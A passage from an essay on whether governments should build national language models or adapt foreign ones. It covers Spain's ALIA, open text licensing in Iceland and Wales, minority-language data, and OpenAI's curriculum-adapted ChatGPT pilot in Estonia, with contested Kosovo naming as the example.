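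This objection supports broader projects as much as it supports fewer projects. Spain's ALIA, which Antonijević Ubois cites as a model for public investment, covers Spanish and the country's other official languages. Governments can also let any developer use the materials. Iceland and Wales persuaded writers and publishers to allow free use of their texts, so a standard language with few speakers can reach a foreign model's training data without a national model. Carefully labelled text from Bosnian Serbs, Croats in Serbia or Taiwanese Hakka speakers would improve every model that learns from it, but it wouldn't give any government control over the default.

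The other option is to adapt a foreign model. OpenAI argues that only a few countries can develop the most advanced models, an argument that also suits its business. It is testing a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum. Its published rule lets a partner government change the language and the lesson plan but not the balance of facts. A government that wants its schools to teach the name *Kosovo i Metohija* without a caveat therefore has a reason to build its own model. But the rule may protect an Albanian-speaking pupil in Serbia better than a government-built model would, as long as OpenAI follows it.
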